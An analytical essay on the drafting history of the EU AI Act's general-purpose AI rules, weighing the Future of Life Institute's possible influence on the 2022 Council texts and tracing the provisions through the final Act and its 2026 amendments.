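On 18 November the member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed to send the final Czech text to the ministers unchanged. The Council of the EU issued it a week later as document 14954/22, and the ministers adopted it on 6 December. The Czech deputy prime minister, Ivan Bartoš, called the result "a delicate balance" in the Council's press release (*Council of EU*, 2022). OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The ambassadors had settled the text 12 days earlier, so the chatbot's success cannot explain the Council's rules.

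The ministers kept the Council's definition of GPAI systems, including the words "and others" at the end of the list of functions, and open-source systems remained covered. The definition of "intended purpose" no longer includes the Slovenian sentence saying that GPAI systems have none. Article 4a limits the developer's duties on GPAI systems mainly to those in Article 4b, but leaves the Act's bans and transparency rules in force. It also makes clear that Article 4b applies even if the developer's customers will train the model further.

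Article 4b keeps the implementing act and the 18-month deadline. The Presidency had corrected the timing problem in the September draft, so the developer's duties to assess and register its system now also wait for the implementing act. It had also added the "specificities of the AI value chain" to the matters the Commission must consider. This could reflect the American concern about control, but FLI and the other signatories had also asked for duties to be assigned according to control, and the phrase favours neither side.

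The Commission would adopt the act under the examination procedure, in which representatives of the member states vote on its draft and the Parliament has no vote. In the cover note, the ambassadors presented this as a benefit because the member states would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied. The arrangement probably also made agreement easier, since the governments could accept duties on developers in principle without first settling what they were.

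The cover note is a less reliable guide to the law. In it, the ambassadors wrote that "certain requirements" would apply to GPAI systems and that the Commission would base its act on a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. Article 4b refers to the Chapter 2 requirements without limiting them to certain ones, and neither the GPAI articles nor their recital mentions a consultation or an impact assessment. The Commission might well have carried out both, but these articles would not have obliged it to.

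On 30 November BusinessEurope (2022), a federation representing European business, welcomed the Council's narrower definition of AI and its work on high-risk classification, but still objected that broad regulation of GPAI systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It also complained about leaving the classification of high-risk systems to an implementing act, because companies could not invest with certainty while they waited. The same reasoning applies to Article 4b, because neither developers nor their customers could yet know what it would require.

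### The CV-screening tool under the general approach

The start-up's tool is clearly on the high-risk list, which includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications". The start-up could argue that its scores are purely accessory to the employer's decision, but that is hard to maintain if the scores determine which CVs anyone reads. It therefore has to meet all the Chapter 2 requirements once the Act applies. The ministers provisionally set that date at three years after the Act's entry into force.

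The US developer's obligations depend on the Commission. If the Commission meets its deadline, both companies will have 18 months to prepare before the Act applies. The implementing act might require the developer to test its model with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. It could also relax the data requirement, because nobody can check so much text for errors. Either measure would "specify and adapt" Chapter 2, so the start-up cannot tell from the general approach whether anyone will have to look for the anti-Muslim bias in the model's training data. Under the French text, the Act itself would have imposed that duty.

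If the Commission misses the deadline, the developer's main duties do not begin. Article 4b has no fallback, such as applying the old list of five requirements until the implementing act is ready. The duty to cooperate in paragraph 5 does not depend on the act, so the start-up could still ask for information about the model. But the developer might have no bias tests to share, because Article 4b would not yet have required any.

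The opt-out also remains. If the developer validly excludes all high-risk uses, it does not have to give the start-up a tested model or any information. If the start-up ignores the exclusion and a rejected applicant tells the developer, the developer must now take "necessary and proportionate measures" to prevent further misuse, which might mean closing the start-up's account. Under the French text, one case of misuse did not oblige the developer to do anything. Closing the account would protect later applicants from this tool, but the model would remain just as biased for the developer's other customers. Article 4b still does not require the developer to look for misuse that nobody reports.

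If the start-up buys its model from a small independent developer instead, that developer is exempt from all of Article 4b, including the duty to cooperate. The developer would lose the exemption if a large technology company bought a big enough stake in it to become its partner enterprise, even though the model and its risks to job applicants would not change.

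## How far FLI's influence can be shown, and what became of the Council's articles

FLI claims some credit for the final Act, writing in its staff profile *Risto Uuk* that he "contributed to shaping the general-purpose AI and systemic risk provisions". The systemic-risk provisions cover the most capable models, and legislators did not draft them until 2023. The claim is therefore about the final law and is not evidence that Uuk influenced the French or Czech texts.

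Jones, writing much closer to the events, claimed less than his headline suggests. He did not write that FLI's advocacy had led to the French proposal, though he did mention that Uuk had presented "concrete proposals" at FLI's workshop just before the French text appeared. But the guests were parliamentary assistants, who do not write Council drafts. Uuk (2026) is also restrained in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, where he writes that FLI "and other stakeholders" warned of the gap in 2021 and credits the French Presidency with pressing the question in the Council.

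### What outsiders say

Politico gave the most favourable outside assessment. In November 2022 it reported, according to a summary by the Armenian news site NEWS.am, that FLI had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments against it. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical expertise, though he thought they sometimes worried too much about technology. Zenner worked in the Parliament, so he was better placed to judge FLI's work there than in the Council. The summary does not name any article that FLI changed or any government that it persuaded.

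Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors business lobbying, stresses the influence of the technology companies on the other side. Its *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes a "fierce Big Tech lobbying offensive" against covering GPAI systems. In *Byte by byte* (2023), the group criticises the Council for leaving the hard questions to the Commission. On that view, the companies failed to keep GPAI systems out of the Act but gained a delay. Both claims are plausible, though the delay also had an obvious appeal for governments, which could agree without settling the details.

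Among scholars, Gstrein and colleagues cite FLI's 2023 position paper in their discussion of definitions, but they do not judge whether legislators followed it.

### Contacts with governments

FLI's EU team had some contact with national governments. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that began on 31 January 2022, Brakel and Uuk named Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France among the countries they had engaged with. They said work in France, the Czech Republic and Sweden was important because of the Council presidency. FLI therefore knew which countries would be writing the drafts, and it had dealt with France in some way more than three months before the French text.

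But they gave no dates, names or topics. In another answer, Brakel said that FLI worked on the AI Act mainly with the EU institutions and approached national capitals mainly about autonomous weapons. Its contact with France may therefore have been about weapons, or the United Nations plan for digital cooperation, rather than GPAI systems.

Germany's lobby register, which covers the parliament and the federal government, gives a clearer idea of what FLI lobbied on. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023) dates FLI's first entry to 31 January 2022 and lists the AI Act as one of two laws on which it lobbied. FLI spent between 20,001 and 30,000 euros on lobbying in 2022, a sum that also covered its work on weapons. In the Bundestag's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), FLI says its aim for the Act is to regulate general-purpose models. Neither entry lists any meetings, and Germany did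 not hold the Council presidency in 2021 or 2022.

No available source records a meeting between FLI and French or Czech officials about the GPAI articles, or quotes a negotiator who credits FLI with them. This absence is only weak evidence against private lobbying, because the public records are limited. FLI is in the EU Transparency Register, but the rule requiring more than 1,400 Commission officials to publish their meetings and minutes has existed only since December 2024, according to Transparency International EU (2026). For the Council, Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* reports that no data on lobby meetings is available, although Meta had announced that it was "in touch" with member states.

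### The shared wording

FLI's draft of March 2022 and the French text of May define GPAI systems by the same list of functions, from speech recognition to translation. FLI had taken the list from the Slovenian recital, and the French Presidency could have kept it from its predecessor's text, so the match does not show that the French copied FLI.

Both texts also put the new rules in Articles 4a to 4c, and FLI published its version first. In its May brief, FLI wrote that the French were already considering a move to Article 4a, but did not explain where the idea came from. FLI may have suggested it, or may have heard of the plan before writing its own draft. The match could also be a coincidence. Article 4 was the last of the Act's general provisions, and EU drafters number an inserted article after the one it follows, so anyone who wanted the rules there would have started with 4a.

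The French Presidency's text matches FLI's articles only loosely. FLI's most distinctive requests were the check by a notified body and the special status of Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, had pressed for Article 15 at a hearing in the Parliament on 21 March (Jones, 2022, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). The French Presidency gave Article 15 no special status, left out the notified body and added exceptions that FLI had not proposed. If French officials worked from FLI's articles, they kept the main idea but little of the wording.

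Even a rare phrase would be uncertain evidence of FLI's influence. FLI wanted developers to comply "to the fullest extent possible", and Mozilla used the same words in November 2022 for its own proposal. If a government had used them too, it could have taken them from either organisation.

Better evidence would be a message or minutes from before 13 May 2022 in which French officials discussed FLI's draft, or an interview in which one of them explained what it had changed. The governments' written comments on Article 52a would also show which states wanted duties on developers, and whether those states had asked for them before FLI published its articles in March. If a French draft from February already contained such duties, FLI's articles cannot have inspired them, although FLI's 2021 paper still might have.

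### Other explanations for the French text

Some governments had their own reasons to reject the Slovenian exemption. Belgium had warned in October 2021 that contracts might leave all the responsibility with the user, and the Slovenian Presidency itself had listed the division of responsibilities as unfinished. A new presidency also has considerable freedom in drafting, so French officials could have reached their position by working through those objections alone.

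Williams, in the New Statesman, attributed the French "U-turn" to a backlash against the Slovenian text. Edwards told him that the exemption had "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers". FLI and ALLAI were both part of that backlash, and FLI later took up ALLAI's argument about the burden on small firms. If that argument persuaded the French, ALLAI deserves at least as much credit as FLI.

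Another possible source is the opinion Voss drafted for the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. Mozilla noted that the committee and the Council both defined GPAI systems by their "generally applicable functions", and that the committee explicitly included open-source models. The shared phrase does not show who influenced whom, because it also appeared in the Slovenian recital. FLI might have influenced the opinion indirectly, because Zenner worked for Voss and valued FLI's expertise, but no available source confirms this.

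Other organisations published their proposals too late to have influenced the French text. Mozilla's paper responded to a Council draft of October 2022. The AI Now Institute and its allies, with more than 50 signatories, argued against exempting GPAI systems only after the Council had adopted its general approach, whose broad definition they recommended as a model.

New AI models may have mattered more. In April 2022 OpenAI presented DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, and Google presented PaLM, a large language model. Such systems could have made the exemption look outdated to officials who had never read anything by FLI.

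French economic interests are another possible explanation. In 2022 most of the companies that would have had to comply were American, and Mistral AI, later France's best-known developer of language models, did not yet exist. By late 2023 Mistral had been founded, and France joined Germany and Italy in blocking rules on the development of such models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). The group blamed the big American companies. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two other watchdogs also pointed to lobbying by Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. If FLI did convince the French government in 2022, the government had changed its mind by late 2023.

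None of these explanations rules out a role for FLI. It had described the gap before the Slovenian text existed and had published complete draft articles two months before the French ones, so some influence is plausible, although the French text can be explained without FLI's influence.

### From Article 4b to the final Act

According to Competition Policy International, Microsoft had told the Czech Presidency in an open letter that it saw "no need" for a section on GPAI systems. The Council kept one. In June 2023 the Parliament instead chose rules for foundation models, the large trained models on which companies build many products, and wrote the developers' duties into the law itself.

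In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) adopted parts of each side's position in *FLI Position Paper*. They preferred the Council's single category of GPAI systems, because a separate category for foundation models might tempt developers to avoid its stricter rules by stopping European firms from building on their systems. They also supported the Council's requirement of a conformity assessment, though they still wanted a notified body to carry it out. But they rejected the implementing act, which they feared would delay the rules further, and the opt-out, which they called a loophole. Mozilla had been willing to accept an implementing act if the law gave the Commission a clear mandate.

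Brakel and Uuk also proposed "know your customer" checks like those in banking. A developer would have to ask its customers what they planned to do with its system, check regularly that they were doing it, and restrict their access if it found a risk. This would have closed a gap in the general approach, which required a developer to act on misuse but not to look for it. In the hiring example, the US developer would have learned about the CV-screening tool at the start. But it would also have learned its customers' business plans, and Brakel and Uuk wanted to limit the checks so that developers could not use this information to compete with their customers.

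On 28 November 2023 the Council of the EU described how its position differed from the Parliament's in a note to the member states' ambassadors. The Council's Article 4b dealt with GPAI systems, while the Parliament's Article 28b dealt with models before anyone built them into a system. The Spanish Presidency thought the same concerns had motivated both articles and proposed merging them.

Its draft required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate the model, document it and inform the companies that built on it. Models with systemic risk would be subject to further duties. The draft identified such models partly by training computation, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and partly by reach, with a threshold of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The measure of reach fits FLI's earlier argument that a flaw in a widely used model spreads to many products.

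The draft still included the Czech solution of an implementing act, but only for GPAI systems that an organisation could use directly for a high-risk purpose. The negotiators reached a political agreement ten days later, on 8 December. The final Act contains neither this rule nor Articles 4a to 4c.

What remains is a set of duties for developers of models. As Uuk summarises them, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

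- keep technical documentation;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models have only the last two duties, unless their model carries systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests on them, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Spanish draft would have required an evaluation of every general-purpose model.

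The duty to inform other companies is the closest successor to the French and Czech articles. In other respects, the final Act is firmer and narrower than the general approach. Developers can learn their main duties without waiting for an implementing act, and they cannot escape them by being small or by forbidding high-risk uses. Article 25 keeps a trace of the opt-out by excusing the original provider of an AI *system* from helping a company that makes the system high-risk, if the provider had clearly ruled out that change. The Act is narrower in that it no longer applies the Chapter 2 requirements to the developer of a general-purpose model as such.

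FLI had asked for duties in the law itself and an end to the general opt-out, and the final Act has both. The Act does not include the notified body or the customer checks. The match is again poor evidence of FLI's influence, because the Parliament had also written the duties into its own text.

### Did ChatGPT make the Act obsolete?

Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports an interview with Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter in the Commission, who blamed part of the Act's problems on the timing of ChatGPT. ChatGPT arrived when the Council was about to finish its position, and the sudden attention created "enormous time pressure". Silicon Continent also mentions FLI's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. If the letter affected the law, it did so after the Council had adopted its general approach.

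Uuk disputes the stronger claim that ChatGPT proved the Act obsolete. He writes that the original proposal had a gap, but that FLI and others saw it in 2021 and ChatGPT only made it "politically impossible to ignore". The timing supports his account, because the Council had settled its rules on GPAI systems before ChatGPT launched.

Uuk's account makes the process look smoother than it was. He describes the Slovenian step as the idea that GPAI "might need its own treatment" but doesn't mention that this treatment was an exemption. Most of the rules now in force date from the hurried negotiations after the launch, so Mazzini's complaint about time pressure is compatible with Uuk's chronology.

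### The law after the 2026 amendments

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models, ordering their removal from the market and fining providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Uuk reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

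Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postpones many of the duties for high-risk systems, including those used in employment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the uses listed in Annex III, the postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027.

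The amendments also introduce a new Article 4a. In the agreed text that the Council circulated in May, it allows providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. It is unrelated to the Council's old Article 4a.

For the CV-screening tool, this reverses the order in which duties would have taken effect under the 2022 general approach, which made the start-up's duties clear but left the developer's to a later act. The US developer already has to document its model and give the start-up the information it needs, while the start-up's duties as provider of a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027. The new Article 4a could help either company test for anti-Muslim bias, since religion counts as sensitive data, but it does not require them to test. If the developer sold its own hiring tool built on the same model, the Commission's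 AI Office alone would supervise that tool, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

Enforcement has begun with requests for information. On 24 November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. He also reported an open letter in which The Future Society and two other organisations urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. The organisations objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.
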